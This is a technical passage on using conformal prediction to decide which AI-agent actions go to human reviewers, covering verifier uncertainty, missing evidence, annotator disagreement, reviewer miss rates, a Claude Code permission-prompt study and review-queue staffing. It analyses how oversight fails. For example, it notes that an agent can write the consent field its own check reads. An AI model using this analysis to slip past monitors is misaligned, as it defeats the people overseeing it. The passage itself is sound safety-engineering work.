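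| Running a long command that deletes only temporary files | The verifier is too weak to work out which files the command matches | A better reading of the same command | Stronger model |
| Refunding an order found in an earlier lookup | The log contains the lookup but not its result, so nobody can tell whose order it is | The result of the lookup | More logging |
| Sending a sarcastic reply to a rude customer | The rule forbids "disrespectful" messages, and informed people disagree about this one | A decision about what the rule means | Owner of the rule |

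The common policy sends all four to a reviewer. This works well for the log deletion. The reviewer could probably also work out the long command, but a stronger model can do it faster. With the refund, the reviewer has to guess or hold up the agent. With the sarcastic reply, the decision depends on which reviewer is on duty, so the next reply of the same kind may get the opposite decision.

### Close calls and weak models

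A verifier may give an action a 40% probability of being unsafe because 40% of the thousands of similar actions in its training data were unsafe, or because its training data included almost nothing like that action. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it remains however much the model learns from the same kind of record. The second kind is epistemic, which means that more training or a better model would remove it.

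*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually apply conformal prediction to classifiers that can express only aleatoric uncertainty. It instead builds prediction sets from credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions. A credal set might put the probability of "unsafe" between 38% and 42% for a familiar close call, and between 5% and 90% for an action the model knows little about. An operator could send the familiar action to a reviewer and the unfamiliar one to a stronger model.

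Another way to detect a weak model is to see how easily one example changes its prediction. Full conformal prediction retrains the model once with the deletion labeled "safe" and once with it labeled "unsafe". If the model readily fits both labels, it had little basis for preferring either. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, call this property formability and connect it to epistemic uncertainty. Formability contributes to the difference in size between full and split conformal sets, and decreases as the model gets stronger or the calibration data grow. The size of a split conformal set alone doesn't isolate formability.

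Most operators would ask a stronger model, as Jung and colleagues did with their chain of judges, but a stronger model helps only if the record contains the answer.

### Missing evidence

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a missing result can matter. Language models checked the planned actions of a customer service agent in a simulated online shop. Each model read the customer's request, what the agent had done so far, and 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 planned actions. The last planned action was either correct or faulty, for example cancelling another customer's order. The shop's software would have accepted all the faulty actions.

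Widening the window also removed evidence. None of the actions in the window had run yet, so a verifier that read eight actions didn't have the results of the first seven. If one of those seven was a lookup of the customer's orders, the verifier had no list of orders to check the cancellation against.

| Verifier | Faulty windows rejected, 1 action | Correct windows rejected, 1 action | Faulty windows rejected, 8 actions | Correct windows rejected, 8 actions |
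|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.5% | 41.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |

On windows of one action, the stronger model was far better than the weaker one at telling correct windows from faulty ones. On windows of eight actions, both models rejected nearly everything. The prompts differed between the two models, and there were only 31 correct windows at each length, so small differences mean little, but the stronger model clearly didn't make up for the missing results.

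These verifiers had to accept or reject. Han and colleagues also gave Llama-3.3-70B a third option, "defer", for when it could neither approve the last action nor find fault with it "with the observations available". The last two columns cover only the windows that the model accepted or rejected.

| Actions in the window | Correct windows deferred | Faulty windows deferred | Decided correct windows rejected | Decided faulty windows rejected |
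|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16.1% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 47.1% | 77.8% |
| 8 | 61.3% | 38.0% | 75.0% | 92.7% |

The model deferred more often as more results went missing, and it usually gave the right reason. On windows with eight actions, 93 of its 95 deferrals cited a missing observation. But it still made mistakes when it didn't defer. Of the 31 correct windows with eight actions, it deferred on 19, accepted only 3 and rejected 9, many of which it should also have deferred on.

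(These rates aren't comparable with those in the accept-or-reject test. The new wording alone cut false rejections at one action from 41.9% to 16.1%, though the model never deferred there.)

Reviewing these deferrals would be a poor use of human reviewers' time. At eight actions, the model deferred on correct windows more often than on faulty ones. If 2% of 1,000 windows were faulty, it would defer on about 608, of which about 8 (1.3%) would be faulty, a lower share than the 2% in the unfiltered traffic.

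Supplying the results of earlier actions worked much better. When Han and colleagues added them back to the eight-action windows in the accept-or-reject test, Llama's false rejections fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. With the same amount of meaningless text instead, the rate was 96.8%, so the improvement came from the content of the results. Results predicted by a model barely reduced false rejections at this length.

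An operator can't log the result of an action that hasn't run. The experiment could include such results only because the researchers had recorded a complete correct run. A real system can run the harmless lookups first, save their results, and then check the action that changes something. Checking in stages also fits the researchers' finding that all six verifiers separated correct from faulty actions best when they checked one or two at a time.

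The effect was weaker in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps with fewer results to restore, where putting the results back removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections. With the "defer" option, the model deferred on 17.5–29% of correct windows of two or more actions. When it did decide, its accuracy did not differ significantly between windows of two actions and windows of eight. Missing results are therefore a major cause of the problem, but not the only one.

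### When there is no single true label

Label coverage loses its meaning when there is no single true label, as may be true of the sarcastic reply. If six of ten annotators call it acceptable and four call it disrespectful, the usual practice is to record the majority answer, "safe", and calibrate on that. The guarantee then applies to how often prediction sets contain the majority answer, which can differ greatly from how often they contain the next annotator's answer.

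Suppose a calibration set has 100 draft replies. All annotators label 50 of them safe, and the verifier gives each of these a 2% probability of being unsafe. Six in ten annotators label each of the other 50 safe, and the verifier gives each of these a 10% probability of being unsafe. The majority label is "safe" for all 100, so half the scores are 0.02 and half are 0.10. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.10, and every reply gets the set {safe}. These sets always contain the majority label, but they contain a randomly chosen annotator's label only 80% of the time, because four in ten annotators label half of the replies unsafe.

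Stutz and colleagues proposed a remedy called Monte Carlo conformal prediction in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023):

1. Collect labels from several annotators for each calibration item.
2. Draw several labels at random for each item, in proportion to the annotators' answers.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for every drawn label and pool the scores.
4. Take the threshold from the pooled scores and build prediction sets as usual.

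If we draw ten labels for each reply, in exactly the annotators' proportions, we get 1,000 scores: 500 of 0.02, 300 of 0.10 and 200 of 0.90. The threshold rises to 0.90. The replies that everyone accepts still get {safe}, because "unsafe" scores 0.98 for them, but the contested ones now get both labels. Stutz and colleagues tested the method on photographs of skin conditions, where calibrating on the experts' majority vote had produced overconfident sets that often left out critical conditions.

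According to *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), one draw per item keeps the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α. With two or more draws, the same item appears more than once in the calibration set, which breaks exchangeability and lowers the proven guarantee to 1 − 2α. At α = 5%, that is 90% instead of 95%, although coverage in practice is often close to 95%. Using several draws still has the advantage of making the threshold depend less on chance.

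The factor of 2 comes from averaging p-values. If a label gets a different p-value from each round of draws, the average isn't necessarily a valid p-value, but twice the average is. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores the full 1 − α coverage guarantee with e-values, which measure evidence in the same way as the fair bets in the sequential test for agent runs. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so averaging over all the draws doesn't weaken the guarantee.

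Both versions guarantee coverage only for the distribution of labels used in calibration, as Daheim and Gurevych emphasise. If an operator hires a crowd to label replies, the sets reflect the crowd's opinions, which may differ from those of the customers or the person responsible for the rule. The method also counts careless labels as opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement into differences in what annotators believe and errors in how consistently they express it. Having annotators label some items twice would help to tell these apart, since different answers from the same person to the same item show inconsistency.

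Even a well-calibrated prediction set doesn't show why a case is ambiguous. The contested reply and the log deletion both get {safe, unsafe}. To send the reply to the owner of the rule, the system needs a separate estimate of how much people would disagree about it.

### Predicting disagreement

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system with such an estimate. They trained one neural network to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators disagree about it. Their disagreement score is

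d = 1 − 2 × |share of annotators who say "toxic" − 0.5|

The score is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the score is 0.6. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and kept only comments with at least ten annotators, which left about 316,000 for training.

The system computes a conformal prediction set for toxicity and a conformal interval for disagreement, both at α = 0.1. It sends a comment to a moderator if the set contains both labels or if the upper end of the interval is above a limit that the moderators choose. They can lower this limit to see more contested comments without changing the toxicity threshold.

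The disagreement estimate was needed because ambiguous sets correlated only weakly with disagreement (about 0.24–0.28). In a version without the estimate, ambiguous sets identified at most about 45% of the comments that counted as contested. They had some value for catching mistakes, since the model's best guess was wrong for 35–42% of the comments with ambiguous sets.

This framework uses a separate test for contested comments but sends them to the same people as the uncertain ones. Routing them differently would be a small change, because the system already records which test a comment triggered. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) could help a rule's owner review the contested comments, because it computes nonconformity scores separately for each annotator, which shows whose judgements a moderation model departs from.

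### Contested comments and costly mistakes

People can disagree about a comment that isn't worth reviewing. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 comments from the same collection, using a cheap commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The study compared two ways of choosing which comments to escalate. The first picks comments whose probability of being toxic, according to the model, is closest to 50%. The second asks the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment is a threat, an insult or obscene, and picks comments for which many of the answers are uncertain.

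Yadav measured how well each method found contested comments by the chance that it ranked a comment from the most contested quarter above one of the others. He also measured the penalties for mistakes and reviews across all escalation rates, with a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review.

| Method | Ranks contested comments higher | Cost measure (lower is better) |
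|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 46% | 0.504 |
| Six narrower questions | 75% | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 50% | 0.546 |

Using the narrower questions to choose comments for human review picked out contested ones but saved almost no money compared with choosing at random. Choosing by the model's ordinary confidence saved money but was no better than chance at finding disagreement among annotators. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 30% of annotators had called it toxic.

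Chow's rule explains why the two goals differ. Like Yadav, we can treat the share of annotators who call a comment toxic as its probability of being toxic. When annotators split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating it has no benefit. Review lowers the expected cost only when the share is between 10% and 50%. The reduction is largest at about 17%, when five in six annotators call the comment harmless.

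Ordinary confidence worked partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a comment a 50% probability, only about 24% of annotators called it toxic, which is fairly close to the 17% at which a review reduces expected loss most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest to 50% was slightly worse than choosing at random. With corrected probabilities, an operator should instead rank comments by the expected loss of the best automatic decision. This did as well as the original confidence scores (0.505) and doesn't depend on the model's overestimation.

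The narrower questions aren't a general way to find disagreement either. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, they ranked contested comments higher only 52% of the time. The ordinary confidence of models built for toxicity detection tracked disagreement better than the narrower questions did, although several of these models had trained on the same comments. The cost results also assume that a human decision is final. That assumption fits a rule owner with the authority to settle the matter better than a reviewer whose colleague might decide the opposite.

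One ruling on whether sarcasm counts as disrespect can settle hundreds of later replies, and neither of Yadav's measures includes that benefit. A contested case may therefore be worth reviewing even if that review alone saves no money.

### Rules that a fixed check can settle

Some rules need no human or model. Simple code can check whether a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but it can't judge whether a disclosure to a customer is adequate. If a system wrongly assigns the disclosure rule to a fixed check, the check will always return yes or no, never an ambiguous set, so nobody will escalate the case.

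In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can tell the two kinds of rule apart. He broke rules into 832 single conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B whether a fixed check could settle each one. Repeating this with varied instructions and wording produced about 22,000 labels. He reports agreement between models as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

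| Conditions from | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Clear cases of either kind | 0.92–0.99 |
| The EU AI Act and US financial guidance | 0.20–0.50 |
| The rules of a deployed credit agent | 0.38–0.64 |

The models made opposite mistakes on regulatory text. GPT-4o assigned only 1% of the conditions that need judgement to a fixed check, compared with 37% for Llama. On the credit agent's rules, all four models tended to choose fixed checks, and GPT-4o's error rate rose to 71%. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later had an error rate of 92%. An operator therefore can't rely on one cautious model everywhere.

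Requiring all four models to agree worked well when the models made different mistakes. When all four labeled a condition as one that a fixed check could handle, the label was correct for 97% of the regulatory conditions but only 83% of the agent's conditions. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory text, but only 57.7% of the new consensus labels were correct.

One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called customer_consent_logged to true without the customer's explicit consent. A fixed check that looked up this field would confirm only that the agent had claimed to have consent, because the agent fills in the field itself. This is another case of missing evidence, and the check needs a record of consent that the agent can't edit.

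Rhodes proposes writing the check first and then testing it. The system uses the check only if it reads fields the agent can't write, changes its answer when the relevant facts change, and gives the same answer when the record is reworded. On the agent's 73 conditions, this method approved 20 checks, 3 of them wrongly, while agreement among the four models had approved 41, 7 of them wrongly. The share of mistakes hardly changed (15% against 17%), and the system had to send many more conditions to a judge.

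The error rates for the credit agent are rough because they depend on only 24 conditions that need judgement. Twenty of those came from rules marked as needing both a check and a judge, and Rhodes counted them as judgement. He argues that models have to sort rules while the agent is running because regulations contain too many conditions for people to sort. That may be true of a whole legal code, but someone could sort this agent's 73 conditions by hand before deployment.

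## How accurately reviewers decide escalated cases

The examples so far mostly assumed that reviewers are always right. When they aren't, an unsafe action can get through in two ways. The verifier can accept it, or the verifier can escalate it and the reviewer can approve it. The end-to-end miss rate is the sum of the two:

end-to-end miss rate = P(accepted | unsafe) + P(escalated | unsafe) × reviewer's miss rate

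In the example of 10,000 actions a day, 200 are unsafe. The verifier accepts 10 of these and escalates 60. If a reviewer approves 20% of the escalated unsafe actions, 12 more get through, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 11% (22 of 200). The conformal guarantee bounds only the share of unsafe actions that the verifier itself accepts.

A smaller α_unsafe only partly offsets this. At 2.5%, the verifier accepts 5 unsafe actions and the reviewer approves 13 of the 65 in the queue, for a miss rate of 9%. Even if the verifier accepted no unsafe actions, the reviewer would see 70 and approve 14, so the rate would still be 7%. Reducing it further requires better reviewers or a verifier that blocks more unsafe actions without escalating them.

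### When escalation is worse than an automatic decision

In the earlier comparison, a verifier with a single cutoff and no reviewers accepted 40 unsafe actions a day. Its total loss was 800, counting 10 per miss and 1 per false alarm. Suppose each review adds 0.3 to the loss, and reviewers wrongly block 10% of the safe actions they see. Their errors add 78 false alarms to the verifier's own 196.

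| Reviewer's miss rate | Unsafe actions let through | End-to-end miss rate | Cost per day, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5% | 628 |
| 10% | 16 | 8% | 688 |
| 20% | 22 | 11% | 748 |
| 50% | 40 | 20% | 928 |
| 86% | 62 | 31% | 1,144 |

If reviewers miss more than about 29% of the unsafe actions in the queue, the system with reviewers costs more than the one without them. If they miss more than half, it also lets through more unsafe actions.

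Reviewers' mistakes also change which actions are worth escalating. If a reviewer misses a share m of unsafe actions and blocks a share f of safe ones, the expected cost of escalating an action is

R + p × m × C_miss + (1 − p) × f × C_false alarm

For the log deletion, with p = 40%, m = 20% and f = 10%, this is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.06 = 1.16. Blocking the deletion has an expected loss of only 0.6, so escalation is worse even without the 0.3 for the review. With the 0.3 included, escalation is better only if the reviewer misses fewer than 6% of unsafe actions.

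| Reviewer's miss rate | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% and 67% |
| 5% | 4% and 43% |
| 10% | 4% and 32% |
| 20% | 5% and 21% |
| 40% | 7% and 12% |
| above 57% | never |

The upper limit falls much faster than the lower one, because a mistaken approval is most likely to cause serious harm when the action is probably unsafe. With fallible reviewers, the system should block more suspicious actions outright. Reviewers are then most useful for actions that are probably safe but not safe enough to run unchecked.

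The table uses the same reviewer miss rate at every p, but the real rate may vary. The operator also has to measure the rate on escalated cases, because Jung and colleagues found that these are often harder for people too. One way to do this is to put known unsafe actions into the queue. If reviewers approve 20 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is roughly 13% to 29%, so even 100 test cases give only a rough estimate.

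### A study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Before Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic classifier, it tested how well people handle them, and it reports the experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

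The post also says that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Giving testers a veto on top of the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

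Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, and a reason to limit how many cases one reviewer gets in a row. But the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start, which could account for some of the drop.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were unsafe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they see.

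Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

The company was studying its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked.

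The study's main limitation for an escalation policy is that its testers were answering a stream of routine requests. A reviewer with a short queue of flagged cases knows that the verifier's result was ambiguous for each one, and in the daily example about 7% of those cases are unsafe. Such a reviewer would probably miss fewer than 86% of the unsafe ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence against asking people to approve everything than against asking them about a few selected cases. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

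### Showing reviewers the prediction set

When a verifier has more than two labels, the prediction set gives the reviewer a shortlist. Whether this helps depends on how well the reviewer can pick the true label from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. An expert verifier picks the true label whenever the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the label coverage. A random guesser picks a label from the set at random. If a system replaces single labels that are right 90% of the time with sets of four that contain the true label 98% of the time, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, while the guesser's falls from 90% to 24.5%.

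*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with nine groups of 50 participants, three groups for each of three tasks. For each task, one group got no help, one saw the model's three most probable labels, and one saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the label coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what that coverage was. Participants could choose any label, on the list or not, and earned more for correct answers.

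The effect sizes below are differences in average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Labels | Average conformal set | Effect of conformal sets compared with no help | Effect compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects photographed from odd angles | 20 | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Judging the emotion in Reddit comments | 10 | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 |
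| Classifying names in Wikipedia sentences | 20 | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the Reddit comments, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. Participants were not consistently faster with conformal sets.

These gains don't carry over directly to an escalation policy. Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, but under the common policy the system decides those cases without a reviewer. Reviewers see only the larger sets, on which people did worse. People without any help also did worse on those items, so cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for the participants too.

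The model alone was also more accurate than the people using its predictions on two of the three tasks. Its top prediction was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, 8 percentage points better than participants with conformal sets. If accuracy were the only goal, it would have been better to let the model decide there. On the photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

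### Restricting reviewers to the set

A system could require reviewers to choose a label from the prediction set, so that they can't ignore a good shortlist. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* and tested it with simulated experts. Under this rule, reviewers don't have to judge when to trust the model, but they are certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the true label.

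Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested prediction sets with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about which of 16 categories an image belonged to. Alone, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version of the system let people choose only labels in the prediction set, while the lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any label. People were more accurate with the strict version across all useful values of α.

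De Toni, Okati and colleagues, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, attribute this to how people used the lenient version. People correctly chose a label outside the set less often than they missed the true label inside it. This is only a partial explanation, because some of those misses were wrong choices within the set, which the strict version also allows.

The experiment also used people's answers to choose α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that someone who picks the true label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. One correct answer then gives information about many values of α, so the search needs far fewer answers than testing each value separately would. Nobody can check this assumption directly, since it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. On average, though, people were more accurate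 with smaller sets, except on very easy images.

The restriction can lead a person to make a wrong decision where they would have been right alone, and average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this "harm". It gives a method for keeping the frequency of harm below a chosen limit, and finds that a lower limit can reduce average accuracy.

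This kind of harm can be serious in a safety check. Suppose the verifier gives an action the set {harmless, mild violation}, but the reviewer notices that the action would leak passwords, which is a severe violation. A strict system wouldn't let the reviewer choose that label. Using the set as a suggestion avoids this problem, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat.

Choosing sets to maximise the reviewer's accuracy can be even more dangerous. De Toni and colleagues show that conformal sets generally don't give the highest human accuracy. In one example, three labels have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can't recognise cases of the most probable label and often chooses it by mistake for the other two. Leaving it out of the set raises the expert's accuracy from 49% to 60%, because the expert then gets every case of the other two right. A conformal set with the usual scores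 includes labels in order of probability, so it can't leave out only the first. If the most probable label were "severe violation", the set that maximised accuracy would make the reviewer miss every severe violation.

### Unequal gains

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran three more randomised trials, with 600 participants in total, to test whether prediction sets help equally with all groups of cases, such as photographs of younger and older people. Some participants saw ordinary conformal sets, and others saw sets calibrated separately for each group to equalise label coverage.

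The table gives the largest differences between groups, first with ordinary calibration and then with separate calibration. The last column is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the sets multiplied a group's odds of a correct answer. A value of 1 means all groups gained equally.

| Task | Groups | Difference in coverage | Difference in average set size | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
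| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Emotion from a recording | Gender | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the gains less equal in all three tasks, although some of the results for individual groups weren't statistically significant. To raise coverage for a group that the model finds hard, calibration has to add labels to that group's sets, and people do worse with larger sets. In the task with recordings, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34% for female speakers and 36% for male speakers. With sets calibrated separately for each group, the increases were 43% and 12%. The researchers therefore recommend equal set sizes instead of equal coverage.

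This doesn't count against a separate threshold for "unsafe", because that threshold limits how many unsafe actions run without review, however well reviewers use the sets. In a binary verifier, equal average set sizes would mean roughly equal escalation rates if no sets are empty. If deletions are harder to judge than file reads, equal escalation rates would leave too many deletions to the verifier or send reviewers too many reads. But the trials do show that better coverage for a difficult kind of action doesn't necessarily improve final decisions about it, so the operator should measure reviewers' miss rate separately for deletions.

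### What coverage leaves out

A reviewer with a prediction set still has to choose a label, and the coverage guarantee provides no rule for doing so. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that this makes the value of a set hard to predict. One reviewer might choose a label first and then check that it is in the set. Another might consider only the labels in the set, and a third might choose the action with the best worst case. A set doesn't show which of its labels is more credible, so there is no single best way to use it to minimize average loss.

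A calibrated probability is easier to use than a prediction set. At the costs used earlier, a reviewer with no other information should approve an action when its probability of being unsafe is below about 9%. Hullman and colleagues add that applied researchers occasionally misread the coverage guarantee as a statement about an individual case.

Their objection becomes more complicated when the reviewer has information the model lacks, which is often the reason for asking a person. Neither the model's probability nor the coverage guarantee reflects that information, so a reviewer who trusts the probability over their own better information can make a worse decision.

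In the randomised trials, people became more accurate with conformal sets, so they can get useful information from a set even without a correct procedure for using it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez showed that an operator can choose α based on how well people decide, instead of fixing the coverage in advance.

But the trials don't show that sets are better than probabilities. In the 2024 trial, the researchers withheld the model's probabilities and the order of the labels, so the results can't be used to compare sets with probabilities. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the cases. The trials also counted every error equally. Hullman and colleagues object to judging decisions by accuracy because some mistakes do more harm than others. A reviewer who blocks nine harmless actions to stop one leak of passwords has an accuracy of 10%, but may have made the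 right choice every time.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites both the trials and this criticism, and concludes that a gap remains between conformal methods and their practical use. It says the gap exists because people usually want to control how errors affect a decision, while a prediction set is only a step towards making one.

### What to send with a yes-or-no question

For a binary verifier, the ambiguous set {safe, unsafe} contains both possible labels, so it rules out neither. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues call a system that always offers every label "useless to the experts". The reviewer can infer from the escalation that the verifier was uncertain, but not which label it rated more likely or why. The trials of prediction sets used between 8 and 20 labels, so they provide no evidence that showing reviewers {safe, unsafe} would help.

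A more useful message contains the verifier's score, the evidence and the rule at issue. For the log deletion, it might look like this:

| What to send | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | 40% unsafe | A starting point for weighing the evidence |
| Evidence | The user's request, the exact command, the list of files and the backup records | Lets the reviewer check facts that the verifier didn't have or couldn't interpret |
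| Rule at issue | "Do not delete data that has no backup" | Tells the reviewer which facts matter |

Suppose that 90% of safe deletions have a backup, compared with 10% of unsafe ones, and that the verifier's 40% doesn't already take backups into account. If the reviewer looks where the message indicates and finds a backup, the odds that the deletion is unsafe fall from 40:60 to (40 × 10):(60 × 90), a probability of about 7%. This is below the 9% cutoff, so the reviewer should approve the deletion. If there is no backup, the probability rises to about 86% and the reviewer should block it.

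Showing the score is also risky because a hurried reviewer might see "40% unsafe", decide the action is probably fine and approve it without opening the backup records. An operator can test for this by hiding the score from a random half of reviewers and comparing how many known unsafe actions each half approves.

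## Matching the escalation rate to the review queue

In the daily example, the verifier escalates 844 of 10,000 actions. At 4 minutes each, these cases take about 56 hours to review. A reviewer with 6 productive hours a day can review 90 cases, so the operator needs 9.4 reviewers, rounded up to ten, to clear the queue each day.

Ten reviewers can handle 900 cases a day, so 844 cases keep them busy 94% of the time. This percentage is their utilisation. Cases can still wait when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Reviewers can't save idle time from the morning for a rush in the afternoon.

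The M/M/c queue is the standard model for estimating the wait. It assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that c reviewers take cases from one shared line. The mean wait before a review starts is then

mean wait = P(all reviewers busy) / (cases reviewers can finish per minute − cases arriving per minute)

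If the 844 cases arrive during the reviewers' 6 hours, they come in at 2.34 a minute, and ten reviewers can finish 2.5 a minute. All ten are busy about 79% of the time. The mean wait is that fraction divided by the spare capacity of about 0.16 cases a minute, which gives about 5 minutes. The wait rises steeply as spare capacity runs out.

| Cases a day | Utilisation of ten reviewers | Mean wait |
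|---|---|---|
| 700 | 78% | 0.7 minutes |
| 800 | 89% | 2.3 minutes |
| 844 | 94% | 5 minutes |
| 880 | 98% | 17 minutes |
| 928 | 103% | Keeps growing |

The last row has only 10% more cases than the example. Reviewers finish 900 of the 928 daily cases, so the backlog grows by 28 a day. After 20 working days, about 560 cases are waiting, and a new case is behind nearly four hours of work.

By Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the arrival rate times the mean wait. Here, 2.34 cases per minute times 5 minutes gives about 12 cases. The law doesn't depend on how arrivals or review times vary, so an operator can also use it to calculate the mean wait from a log. If an average of 60 cases are waiting and 2.34 arrive each minute, the mean wait is about 26 minutes.

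The 5-minute wait assumes that the ten reviewers share one queue. If each had a separate queue, the mean wait would be about an hour, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. The figure also assumes that cases arrive during working hours, but agents can run all night. If the 844 cases arrived evenly over 24 hours and all ten reviewers worked the same 6 hours, about 630 cases would be waiting each morning and the mean wait would be almost nine hours.

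### What a smaller α costs in staff

As long as no sets are empty, lowering α widens the prediction sets, reduces automatic errors and lengthens the queue. In the earlier example, reducing α_unsafe from 5% to 2.5% avoided 5 misses and added 305 actions to the queue each day. The new total of 1,149 actions a day requires 12.8 reviewers instead of 9.4. Avoiding one miss takes about four more hours of review.

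With the earlier losses of 10 for a miss and 0.3 for a review, the smaller α isn't worthwhile. The 305 extra reviews add about 92 to the total loss and prevent at most 50. The smaller α would reduce the total loss only if the loss for a miss were more than about 18. Each extra review prevents a loss of at most 0.16 on average, compared with the break-even value of 0.60 calculated earlier for the whole policy. The 0.60 is an average over all reviews, so it can't be used to judge whether the next 300 are worthwhile.

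### Choosing α for a fixed number of reviewers

Often the number of reviewers is fixed, and the operator has to choose an α to suit it. Suppose the operator has ten reviewers and wants utilisation of at most 90%, which keeps the mean wait under 3 minutes and allows 810 cases a day. The operator tries several values of α_unsafe, computes the thresholds for each, and counts how many of last month's actions each would have escalated. The count needs no labels, because escalation depends only on the verifier's scores. In this table, the rows for 5% and 2.5% come from the daily example, and the rest are invented.

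| α_unsafe | Expected misses a day | Cases a day | Reviewers' worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1,900 | 21.1 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 1,149 | 12.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 844 | 9.4 |
| 6% | 12 | 780 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 20 | 610 | 6.8 |

The smallest α that fits the review queue is 6%. But the operator used the calibration data to choose it, and the conformal guarantee assumes that α is chosen before seeing that data.

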